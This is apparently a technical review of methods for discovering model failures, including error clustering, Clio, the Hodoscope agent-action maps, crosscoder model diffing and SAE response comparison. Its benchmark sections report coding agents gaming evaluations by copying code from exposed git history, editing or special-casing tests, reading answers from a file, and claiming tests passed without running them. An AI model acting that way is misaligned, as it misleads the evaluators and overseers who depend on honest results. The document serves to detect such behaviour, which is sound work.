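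A coherent slice can mislead because of how the algorithms select images. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right about 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors might return only the other 10%. Every image in the slice would show zebras with people, and the classifier's accuracy on them would be 0%. Without the photographs that the method left out, a reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier can't handle such scenes.

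People also described the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30%, all three descriptions were different. These figures probably understate the disagreement, because the researchers counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators judged them so.

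The study is small and concerns one image classifier, but the same gap can arise with any cluster. Several results in earlier sections, such as the share of BERT's word clusters that annotators found meaningful, show only that the groups are coherent enough for people to describe. They don't show that the model responds to the property people describe, or that it treats other inputs with that property the same way.

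Suppose a cluster of agent transcripts contains many shortcuts, and every task in it mentions a deadline. A researcher might naturally label it "cuts corners under time pressure". To test that label, the researcher would need tasks with deadlines from outside the cluster, including those where the agent behaved well, and similar tasks without deadlines. If the agent takes shortcuts equally often with and without deadlines, the label is wrong, even if it fits the cluster well.

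A language model that writes labels has the same problem if it sees only the cluster's members. Better models will write more fitting descriptions, but even a perfect fit to the displayed items doesn't show whether a description fits the others. Konforti and colleagues make a related objection, that a separate language model's explanation is disconnected from the classifier it is meant to explain. They instead use classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then base their answer on those concepts. Grouping errors by the concepts responsible ties the explanation to the classifier's computation, but this works only for classifiers built this way, and a failure that involves none of the named concepts would have no suitable label.

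Checking labels has at least become easier. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, use a language model to find the examples in a dataset that match a description. Their example hypothesis is that a toxicity filter makes more mistakes on comments related to Muslims. A keyword search would miss a comment that mentions only Saudi Arabia or Turkey, but a language model can include it. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for image tasks, scores how well each item fits a hypothesis and checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. Tools like these make disagreement between readers less of a problem, because a researcher can test all of the readers' descriptions.

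### ErrorMap

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, use a language model both to group errors and to label the groups. Their method, ErrorMap, produced ErrorAtlas, a taxonomy of language models' failures.

1. For each wrong answer, a language model reads the question, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires, finds the first major error and gives it a short label.
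2. The language model reads these labels in batches, proposes categories, revises them after each batch and reviews the final list.
3. It assigns every label to one category. Repeating the last two steps within a category gives subcategories.

The similarity measure is the language model's judgement, not a distance between vectors. The instructions also shape the result, since they specify categories that reflect skills the tested model failed to show. The method produced 17 categories from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The most common were missing a required element (16%), misinterpreting the specification (12%) and faulty logical reasoning (9%).

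*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites this taxonomy as its strongest single piece of evidence that language models' failures cluster. The taxonomy is weak evidence for that claim because the instructions require a list of categories and forbid vague ones such as "Other". Like k-means, the method therefore returns groups whether or not the failures naturally form any.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that the categories cover 95.2% of the failures, but they built the taxonomy from those same failures. In another test, a second language model was given failures, each with its assigned category and a randomly chosen one, and chose the assigned category 92% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and many of the random alternatives must have been easy to reject, since a calculation mistake is unlikely to be mistaken for an unjustified refusal. Choosing between "logical reasoning error" and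 "incomplete reasoning" would be a harder test.

A comparison of two Gemini models comes closest to a test on new data. The finished categories were applied to all of the two models' failures on one group of benchmarks, and the second language model chose the assigned category 93% of the time. However, those benchmarks had also been used to build the categories. A more convincing test would leave out several benchmarks, build the categories from the rest and count how many of the excluded failures fit.

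A taxonomy rebuilt with reworded instructions and a sample one and a half times as large recovered 88% of the original categories, while one rebuilt with a smaller language model and half the original sample recovered 52%. The researchers matched the categories by hand, and some matches are loose, such as "naming/symbol error" with "data retrieval or lookup error".

Individual diagnoses are less stable. The researchers reworded the instructions for the first step and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 25% of the pairs, the two labels described different errors. Most of the other pairs differed only in how specific or complete the labels were. Johnson and colleagues' participants disagreed about slices in much the same way, but here the differing labels came from a single language model.

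Ashury-Tahan and colleagues present missing elements as a common failure that researchers have neglected. That may be a useful finding about frequency, but incomplete answers are hardly a new kind of error. The category closest to a safety concern is "inappropriate refusal", which the taxonomy defines as an unjustified or overly strict refusal. One of its subcategories, "failure to refuse disallowed", is nearly the opposite. A reader of only the 17 main labels would not learn that the group includes cases where a model should have refused and didn't.

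ErrorMap also starts from answers that a benchmark has marked wrong. If a coding agent edits a failing test so that it passes, the benchmark may mark the task as solved, and the taxonomy will then omit the case. A search for that kind of behaviour has to include tasks marked as solved, as Hodoscope does by grouping agents' actions regardless of the final score.

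## Grouping agent transcripts and comparing them across models

A method that includes runs a benchmark has marked as solved needs a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on correct answers. One option is to have a language model summarise each transcript and then compare embeddings of the summaries. This works on any collection of transcripts and doesn't require access to a model's internals, but the groups depend heavily on what the summaries mention and leave out.

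### Clio and coordinated misuse

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, which Anthropic built for conversations between its Claude models and the public. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. The system embeds the answers and groups them with k-means, and a model titles each cluster after reading a sample from it. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, the system recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

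Some clusters showed misuse that was not visible in any single conversation. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the requests broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and concluded that the accounts were working together, which the rules forbid, and removed them. In another, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. In a third case, heavy traffic came from several accounts whose owners turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

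These are unsought findings, because the rules already covered all three. Anthropic also ran Clio on conversations about US politics before the 2024 election to look for unknown harms. Most of the activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which the rules also already banned.

All of this concerns what users did. Clio's best evidence about how models behave comes from Anthropic's safety classifiers, the models that flag harmful conversations. A language model scored how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers looked for clusters where its scores disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they often flagged the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures as harmful. Probably nobody would have thought to test for the second error. However, the researchers treated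 the language model's scores as correct, so the comparison can't reveal mistakes that both systems make.

### Hodoscope and the density difference

Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built for AI agents, groups individual actions instead of whole conversations and compares how common they are across models. The idea is that misbehaviour is rarely spread evenly, so an action that is common in one model's runs and rare in other models' runs is a good place to look for it. Hodoscope can also compare the same model's actions on two sets of tasks.

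1. Split every run into actions. An action is one use of a tool, such as a shell command, together with the output that came back.
2. Have a language model summarise each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why. The instructions tell it to leave out the names of projects, files and functions, and to say so if the action failed. A command that prints twenty lines of a file from Django, a web framework, becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file".
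3. Embed the summaries.
4. Place the embeddings on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep each item's nearest neighbours close at the cost of distorting larger distances. Smaller groups count for more at this step, so that the largest group doesn't dictate the layout.
5. Estimate how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, and subtract the average density of the other groups.
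6. Let a person explore the map, or give them a ranked list of actions to read.

For the fifth step, the program puts a small bell-shaped bump on every action in a group and adds up the bumps. It scales the total to 1, so a group with more actions does not automatically look denser. If *f*<sub>g</sub>(*p*) is the resulting density of group *g* at point *p*, and there are *K* groups, the density difference is

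Δ<sub>g</sub>(*p*) = *f*<sub>g</sub>(*p*) − (1/(*K* − 1)) Σ<sub>g′≠g</sub> *f*<sub>g′</sub>(*p*)

Here is an example with three models and three places on the map:

| Actions at this point | Density, model A | Density, model B | Density, model C | Difference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading source files | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | −0.03 |
| Searching the project's history | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.03 | +0.18 |
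| Editing tests | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Reading files is model A's most common behaviour, but it does not stand out because the other models do it too. The map would show the history searches in red. Editing tests may be the worst of the three behaviours, but the comparison hides it because all three models do it equally often.

The ranked list starts with the action where the density difference is largest. After that, each action's score is a weight based on its density difference, multiplied by its distance from the nearest action already on the list. Weights range from 0.1 to 1 for positive differences and from 0 to 0.1 for negative ones. An action with a weight of 1 that is 0.1 away from a listed action scores 0.1, while one with a weight of 0.2 that is 2 away scores 0.4 and is added first. The list therefore covers more of the map instead of repeating the same behaviour.

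A flat map can mislead, as the dispute over metaphors for time showed. The risk is smaller here because reviewers use the map only to choose where to look. They click on a point, read the original command and its output, and decide whether anything is wrong.

### The flaw in Commit0

In the Commit0 benchmark, an agent gets a real software project with most of its code removed and has to write the missing code. Zhong and colleagues compared the runs of 15 models. The map for MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of commands that search a project's history. The benchmark had left the full history in place, so the agent could find the original code there and copy it back.

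The runs came from OpenHands, an organisation that publishes a ranking of coding models. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, confirms the flaw and gives the results before and after OpenHands removed the history:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
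| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The evidence is strong for MiniMax-M2.5, which lost most of its score and took nearly four times as long once it had to write the code itself. Anyone can also read the commands it ran. The evidence for the other four models is weaker. Every score in the table is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, while each of the others lost two, a change that might come from running the test again. DeepSeek's model also became faster after the fix, which would be unexpected if copying had been saving it time.

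*Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026), the developers' blog post announcing the tool, adds that Claude Opus also copied from the history. This would not have hidden the cluster, because MiniMax-M2.5 was compared against 14 models, and one of them cheating just as often would lower the difference by only a fourteenth. If only two models were compared and both cheated equally often, there would be no difference.

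Someone had already reported the trick on SWE-bench in September 2025, but nobody had documented that Commit0 allowed it too or that a leading model's score depended on it. That part is an unsought finding, since it is a plain case of reward hacking. A search for history commands in the Commit0 transcripts would have found it in minutes, but apparently nobody had run one. This is still one of the most useful results in the field of unsupervised grouping, because it concerns a capable, current model, it led to a correction, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on the clusters.

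### Two known exploits

The other two tests were designed to rediscover known behaviours. One used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the ordinary SWE-bench versions. Several clusters appeared only on the impossible tasks. In some, the agent changed what a test expected, and in others it added code for a special case or a hidden variable to satisfy one particular test. Grouping the actions this way is useful because a single cheating score from a judge would not distinguish these strategies.

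The other test compared SWE-bench runs by the coding model iQuest-Coder-V1 with runs by four other models. iQuest's developers had first evaluated it with the project history exposed. Searches of the project history made up only 2.0% of iQuest's actions (79 of 4,006) but formed a prominent cluster. Zhong and colleagues report finding this cluster without using what was already known about the problem.

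### How much reading the ranking saves

To measure the saving, the researchers wrote strict rules that pick out clear cases of each exploit, such as an edit to a test file on ImpossibleBench. They then recorded how far down the list the first such action came. They repeated this ten times, each time with a random half of the data, and tried removing parts of the method. The averages were:

| Version | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench (iQuest) |
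|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No use of density at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries (raw text embedded) | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Cheaper summarising and embedding models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN instead of density difference | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full method found a confirmed case within about four actions on every test, 6 to 23 times sooner than reading actions at random. How much sooner depended mostly on how common the exploit was. On Commit0, 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions matched the rule, so reading at random would have turned one up after about six actions. On ImpossibleBench, the share was 1.1%.

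The second row is the most interesting because it tests the comparison, which is supposed to be the central idea. The comparison made no difference on Commit0 and almost none on SWE-bench, probably because history searches already formed a dense cluster within the model's own runs, so a method that starts from dense areas finds them anyway. On ImpossibleBench, edits to test files were a small part of a lot of normal work, and without the comparison the first such edit ranked 62nd on average, with wide variation between repeats. By another measure, the comparison did help a little on Commit0, where the first 20 actions on the list included 5.6 confirmed cases with it and 3.7 without it.

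A method that picks actions far apart on the map, ignoring density, was on average slower than random reading on all three tests. It favours one-off oddities, most of which are harmless. HDBSCAN had a similar problem. Zhong and colleagues fitted it to the other groups' actions and ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted, which can't distinguish a single strange action from a habit. HDBSCAN did worse than the full method on every test, even though they used the known answers to choose its minimum cluster size.

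Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where the first case fell from third place to 31st without them. They are also the main expense, at about $35 for 11,855 actions, or roughly $3,000 for a million, though the cheaper models in the table would reduce this. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system for monitoring agents in commercial use that avoids the expense by embedding each step directly, so a language model only has to name the clusters. Dar acknowledges that long blocks of code within a step can distort the clusters, which fits Zhong and colleagues' result for raw text.

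These positions call for some caution because they count only actions from the group that had the problem, and a reviewer doesn't know in advance which group that is. Reading the first four actions for each of the 15 Commit0 models would mean reading 60, which is still very little. More importantly, a reviewer could see a case without recognising it. The SWE-bench rule counts any `git log` command, but a judge model called one of these commands routine, and a person who saw it third on a list might well agree. A reviewer would probably recognise the exploit from the cluster and what the agent did next. Zhong and colleagues' own reviews provide better evidence, since they took under ten minutes and no more than 12 actions per test, although Zhong and colleagues know the tool better than other reviewers would.

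### Was nothing assumed?

Zhong and colleagues describe the method as working "without prior assumptions about what counts as problematic". That fairly describes the software, which never labels an action good or bad. But the people using it still made choices, some of which were closer to hypotheses than others.

The choice of groups matters most. On Commit0, the researchers compared all the available models, which they could have done without a particular behaviour in mind. On ImpossibleBench, they compared tasks designed to make agents cheat with tasks that were not, and nobody would choose those groups to look for flattery or leaked passwords. The method could separate known cheating strategies from ordinary work, but the researchers had already grouped the tasks by where they expected cheating. Comparing groups greatly improved the ranking only on ImpossibleBench, so the best evidence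 for the central idea comes from the least open-ended of the three tests.

The researchers also chose the summarising instructions, which they wrote with the help of 19 hand-picked actions from ImpossibleBench, none of which involved cheating. They revised the wording until similar actions in different projects had similar embeddings. They did no tuning on Commit0 or the iQuest runs, and regard both as fresh tests. Commit0 is the cleaner test because the iQuest runs share some projects with ImpossibleBench, whose tasks are altered SWE-bench tasks.

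These instructions could also hide certain behaviours. They tell the summariser to leave out file paths, which helps to group similar work across projects. But if an agent reads a password file unrelated to its task, the summary might say only that it read a file, omitting the path that reveals the problem. The instruction about motive could lead the summariser to repeat an agent's excuse for cheating. The developers report in their blog post that judge models often accept such excuses when they are sophisticated. Reviewers can always click through to the original action, but the summary may give them no reason to do so.

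### What the comparison misses

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs at least two groups and loses much of its advantage when a misbehaviour is equally common in all of them. They also note that a misbehaviour that occurs in very few runs may not form a visible cluster, and that a distinctive cluster may be harmless, since models can debug in different ways.

Comparing models only reveals behaviours that are more common in some models than in others. This could become more of a problem if developers train their models in similar ways, because the comparison will not reveal a flaw that every model exploits. Comparing one model's runs on several benchmarks might reveal it, but would also show every legitimate difference between the benchmarks, giving the reviewer more to read.

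A single action may also be the wrong unit to analyse. Some misbehaviour consists of steps that are each unremarkable, such as reading a customer list for one task and later sending an email for another. Hodoscope lets a reviewer move backwards and forwards through a run, but the reviewer has to notice something first.

### From a discovered group to a directed search

Once a reviewer has recognised a behaviour, they can search for it directly across all the transcripts. Zhong and colleagues tested this by adding six examples of cheating from the ImpossibleBench clusters to a judge model's instructions, with comments on what was wrong in several of them. The judge's original instructions were already to look for cheating and never accept changes to tests.

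The table shows two measures. The first is the chance that the judge rates a cheating run as more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing would give 50%. The second is the share of cheating runs the judge catches when it wrongly flags 5% of honest runs.

| Judge | Ranks cheating higher, without examples | With examples | Cheating caught, without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.9% | 68.4% | 0% | 0% |
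| GPT-4.1 | 67.9% | 71.2% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90.5% | 90.7% | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.7% | 92.6% | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples improved the two weaker judges and made the strongest much worse. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a strong judge already recognises these patterns, and that the examples may make it focus on them and rely less on its own reasoning. They tried only one set of examples, so a different set might do less harm. Switching to a better judge helped far more than the examples did.

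Discovered groups should be less useful here than in some other cases, because editing a test is a familiar form of cheating and the judge had instructions about it. The history search is a more promising case, since a description of the exploit changed a judge's verdict. That was a single example, though, and nobody seems to have measured the effect over many transcripts.

Developers already turn discoveries into checks in other ways. Dar's system lets a team write a test for each problem it understands, such as an agent leaking a secret into a report, and the test fails if the problem comes back. *TraceDance* (2026) starts from 20,000 real sessions with two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw. One language model extracts behaviours that might be undesirable, a stronger one groups equivalent behaviours, and the researchers choose recurring groups that they can locate from events in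 the logs. They built benchmarks for 28 of these groups, including one in which agents claim that tests passed without having run any. The first step relies on a model to recognise undesirable behaviour, so it could miss the history search for the same reason that the judge did.

A check for cheating covers only the strategies someone has already found. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, reports that all four of the agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating, either through leaked project history or web searches for the solution. Poolside removed the history and built a judge to detect these strategies. The judge and a manual review found no significant cheating in Poolside's own runs. This is reassuring about the two known strategies, but any other trick would have been found only if the manual reviewers happened to notice it.

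Grouping can also help when the target is already known. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues present Meerkat, which clusters whole transcripts and gives an AI agent the clusters and a written description of the violation to look for. In their tests, an agent that searched without the clusters often failed on large collections.

Meerkat found that the top-ranked entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, another test of agents, was feeding its model correct answers in a file. When the researchers replaced the affected results with those of the next-best entry that used the same model, the score fell from 81.8% to 71.7% and the entry dropped from first place to 14th. On CyBench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, about four times the rate reported in earlier audits. These runs spanned 13 tasks and four models,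 so a comparison between models might well have shown nothing unusual.

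## Comparing the internals of two models

Unlike Hodoscope, which compares what agents do, model diffing compares the models' internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines it as the search for differences between two models' features or circuits. A feature may exist in only one model, or both may have it but use it differently.

Comparing two models, or model diffing, is a narrower task than listing all of a model's behaviours, because the researcher can ignore everything the two models have in common. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) make this case for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on more specific examples). Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so it should change less, and many worrying behaviours, such as reward hacking and sycophancy, emerge during fine-tuning.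 They wonder whether model diffing could have stopped OpenAI from releasing an extremely sycophantic update, but they did not test any method on that update. Like Hodoscope, model diffing will not reveal a flaw that both models share.

### One dictionary for two models

Two models' activations can't be compared number by number. The vectors may have different lengths, and the tenth number in one has no particular relation to the tenth in the other. A crosscoder gets around this by describing both models with the same features. It is an SAE with a single list of feature values but a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use a version that works as follows:

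1. Run the same text through models A and B and record an activation vector from a middle layer of each, *x*<sup>A</sup> and *x*<sup>B</sup>.
2. Each encoder gives every feature a score, and the crosscoder averages the two scores.
3. Keep the highest averages, about 200 per token, and set the rest to zero. The result is the list of feature values *z*.
4. Each decoder rebuilds its own model's vector from *z*.

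Every feature *i* therefore has two directions, *d*<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup> and *d*<sub>i</sub><sup>B</sup>, one for each reconstruction. Training minimises the total error:

‖*x*<sup>A</sup> − Σ *z*<sub>i</sub>*d*<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>‖² + ‖*x*<sup>B</sup> − Σ *z*<sub>i</sub>*d*<sub>i</sub><sup>B</sup>‖²

The models may split text into tokens differently. If one reads "1989" as a single token and the other reads "198" and "9", the program pairs the activation at "1989" with the one at "9".

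The relative decoder norm measures how far a feature belongs to one model:

*R*<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup> = ‖*d*<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>‖ / (‖*d*<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>‖ + ‖*d*<sub>i</sub><sup>B</sup>‖)

If a feature's direction has length 3 in model A and length 1 in model B, its relative norm is 0.75. A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. A value near 1 suggests that only A has the feature, and a value near 0 suggests that only B does.

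### Why shared features crowd out the others

Crosscoders tend to learn shared features, which are the ones a comparison is meant to set aside. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains this by weighing how much a feature reduces reconstruction error against the sparsity penalty it adds. Suppose a feature lowers the error by 5 in each model it serves and adds a penalty of 2 per model. A shared feature then has a net benefit of 6, and an exclusive one only 3. When there are more concepts than features, training therefore fills most of the dictionary with shared features. To be learned, an exclusive feature has to reduce the error more, for example by responding to several unrelated patterns.

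They saw signs of this when they compared a base model with a fine-tuned version. The exclusive features, which were of most interest, were also the hardest to interpret, because they were active about ten times as often as the shared ones and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts.

A feature can appear exclusive to one model when both models have it. Dumas and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, and found thousands of "chat-only" features, but most were present in both models at different strengths. The sparsity penalty caused these errors, because it can shrink a direction to zero in the model where a concept matters slightly less, or split one shared concept into two features, one for each model. Keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, as in step 3, removed these artefacts. The remaining chat-only features were easy to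 interpret and included one for harmful requests and one for false statements by the user.

The crosscoder was still biased towards shared features, so Dumas and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. They added each method's reconstructed difference to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's later layers. The SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's. For a model and its fine-tuned version, the simpler SAE may well be better. It doesn't work for unrelated models, whose activations can't be subtracted from each other.

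### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's solution for unrelated models is the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. It divides the features into three sets before training: *I*<sub>A</sub> for model A, *I*<sub>B</sub> for model B and *I*<sub>S</sub> for both. The loss becomes

‖*x*<sup>A</sup> − Σ<sub>i∈I<sub>A</sub>∪I<sub>S</sub></sub> *z*<sub>i</sub>*d*<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>‖² + ‖*x*<sup>B</sup> − Σ<sub>i∈I<sub>B</sub>∪I<sub>S</sub></sub> *z*<sub>i</sub>*d*<sub>i</sub><sup>B</sup>‖² + α*L*<sub>aux</sub>

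The last term revives features that have stopped activating. A feature in *I*<sub>A</sub> is not used to reconstruct *x*<sup>B</sup>, so training does not optimize it for B. In the main experiments, each model had about 6,550 exclusive features, 5% of the total of 131,072.

The relative decoder norm of a reserved feature is exactly 1 or 0 by construction, so it is no longer evidence of a real difference between the models. This crosscoder has 6,550 "exclusive" features per model however similar the models are, just as k-means always returns K groups. Researchers need another way to tell which of these features reflect real differences.

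Jiralerspong and Bricken first used artificial data, where they knew which concepts each model had. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction, and made 51 exclusive to each model. They applied a random linear transformation to model B's directions to imitate a different architecture. They counted a concept as found if at least one feature had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8.

Over five runs, the dedicated version found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or a design from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that reserves some features for shared concepts. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the situation in real models. It usually came with more false positives. Some were shared concepts assigned to a single model, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that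 in a safety audit, missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That seems right as long as somebody has the resources to check the reserved features, of which two models have about 13,000 between them.

### The exclusivity score

Real models come with no list of true concepts, so the researchers devised an exclusivity score. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and used this map to translate a feature's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction. Claude 4.1 Opus rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the score is 6 minus that rating.

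The comparison used only features that were interpretable and had a clear steering effect. The dedicated crosscoder's reserved features scored 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's most lopsided features, many of which scored 1. Shared features scored about the same in both designs.

Even a feature that scores 5 may represent a concept that both models have learned. In one of the paper's examples, adding a Llama feature for floating islands made Llama write about floating islands, while adding the translated direction to Qwen made it repeat phrases such as "the user is the user". Qwen's training data presumably mentioned islands too, so the translation may have failed. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that the representation is exclusive, and say that the other model may well have learned the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives similar advice for comparing a model with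 its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, and current methods can't tell a rotated feature from a new one, so a feature's exclusivity is a hypothesis that needs further testing.

### What the crosscoder found

The researchers compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Claude described each feature from the texts that activated it most and flagged any that might relate to harmful behaviour. The researchers then examined flagged features and tested them by steering. They report that most of the features exclusive to one model did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour.

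They found a feature in Qwen for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives. Qwen normally refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced something like propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Across 30 prompts, steering moved Qwen's alignment rating in both directions but barely affected Llama's. The feature appeared in all five training runs, which varied in random seed and in the share of reserved features, while narrower features, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. The DeepSeek model had a similar feature, but this is not independent confirmation because DeepSeek made that model by further training a version of Qwen3-8B.

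In Llama, strengthening a feature for American exceptionalism turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority, while weakening it had no interpretable effect. The feature appeared in four of the five runs.

A feature in GPT-OSS-20B controlled copyright refusals. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the protected text instead of reciting it.

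| Feature | Would a researcher have predicted it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment (Qwen) | Yes, and these researchers did | Rediscovery |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | Yes, and these researchers did | Candidate |
| Copyright refusal (GPT-OSS-20B) | Probably, though these researchers did not | Unsought finding at most |

Jiralerspong and Bricken say earlier work had led them to expect the ideological features. The American feature remains a candidate because steering shows what a feature can make a model do, which may differ from what the model usually does. Llama's unsteered answer was balanced. To confirm a pro-American slant, someone would have to find it in unsteered answers.

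The copyright feature is their example of an "unknown unknown", a behaviour they didn't know about beforehand. But OpenAI's chatbots were already known for declining to print song lyrics, so if those count as comparable models, this is a rediscovery too. The behaviour also looks like a safeguard OpenAI intended, and anyone could have found it by asking for the text of a recent novel.

The selection of features was less open-ended than the training. Claude's instructions for flagging features listed types of harm, including "censorship or information filtering", along with a catch-all for other concerning patterns, so it is less surprising that the researchers noticed a censorship feature. A feature for a harmful behaviour could have gone unexamined, like thousands of others, if its description sounded innocent.

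### Comparing responses with SAE features

Another method needs less compute because it compares the two models' responses instead of their internals. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collect the models' responses to the same prompts and feed them all to a third model, the "reader", which has an SAE attached. Their reader was Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE of 65,536 features. Each response becomes an embedding with one number per feature, which is the feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Every feature has a description, so each number in the embedding can be interpreted.

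For each feature, the method calculates the share of each model's responses in which the feature is active, then subtracts one model's share from the other's. To find what is distinctive about one model among many, it subtracts the highest share among the other models from the target model's share. For example, if a feature is active in 30% of the target's responses and the highest share among the other models is 10%, the difference is 20 percentage points. A language model then turns the features with the largest differences into at most ten hypotheses, and another language model checks each hypothesis against the responses.

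On 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. For example, it pointed out that a riddle about eggs in a carton ended with a question about a basket. In another comparison, LLaVA-Next, a text-and-image model, sometimes added odd remarks containing "nobody" or "everybody", which were rarer in the model it came from. After declining a sexual request, it added "nobody likes a dirty talker". Asking for clarification and producing stray text are both familiar behaviours, so these findings are unsought only if nobody had reported these differences between the models.

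A third comparison is closer to a safety concern. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, the share of its answers to coding problems that showed structured thinking was 19 points higher. But the baseline had no instruction, so the difference could come from having any instruction rather than from the mention of evaluation.

Jiang and colleagues also asked language models to list the differences between pairs of responses, then summarised or clustered the lists. The SAE's hypotheses had larger frequency differences on average and took 2 to 8 times fewer tokens to produce. The reduction in tokens was greatest when comparing many models, because each response needs only one embedding, while a language model must process the responses again for every comparison.

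About 4,000 of the dictionary's features had no description. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because Goodfire, the company that published the SAE, had removed many harmful features. Someone using the dictionary to look for harmful behaviour may therefore be missing some of the features they need most.

### Can a language model simply state the differences?

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) tested the SAE method against an improved language-model baseline. In the baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between two models' responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts. The baseline then removes the models' names from the lists, embeds the differences and clusters them with HDBSCAN, and Gemini summarises each cluster as a hypothesis. The baseline is therefore also a form of unsupervised grouping, but it groups descriptions of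 differences instead of features.

They scored the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is how often the behaviour distinguishes the two responses, and its accuracy is how often the predicted model is the one that shows it. A measure like Jiang and colleagues' combines the two as frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that distinguishes the responses in 10% of cases, always as predicted, scores 0.1, as does one that distinguishes them in every case but matches the prediction only 55% of the time.

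When the two measures were separated, the methods performed about equally well, and language models rated their hypotheses as about equally interesting. The baseline's hypotheses were more abstract. For example, its hypothesis about a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was that it "uses tables", while the SAE method's was that it produces more pipe and hyphen characters. A count confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The change was harmless, but it was undocumented, so no one was looking for it. The SAE method was more accurate on this pair of models (72% against 63%) and may have an advantage when differences are subtle.

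Both methods detected harmful advice from a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Only the baseline detected that the model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. Neither method detected that another model had learned to assume its user was female. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal this assumption, and even on those, the fine-tuned model made it no more often than the original model.

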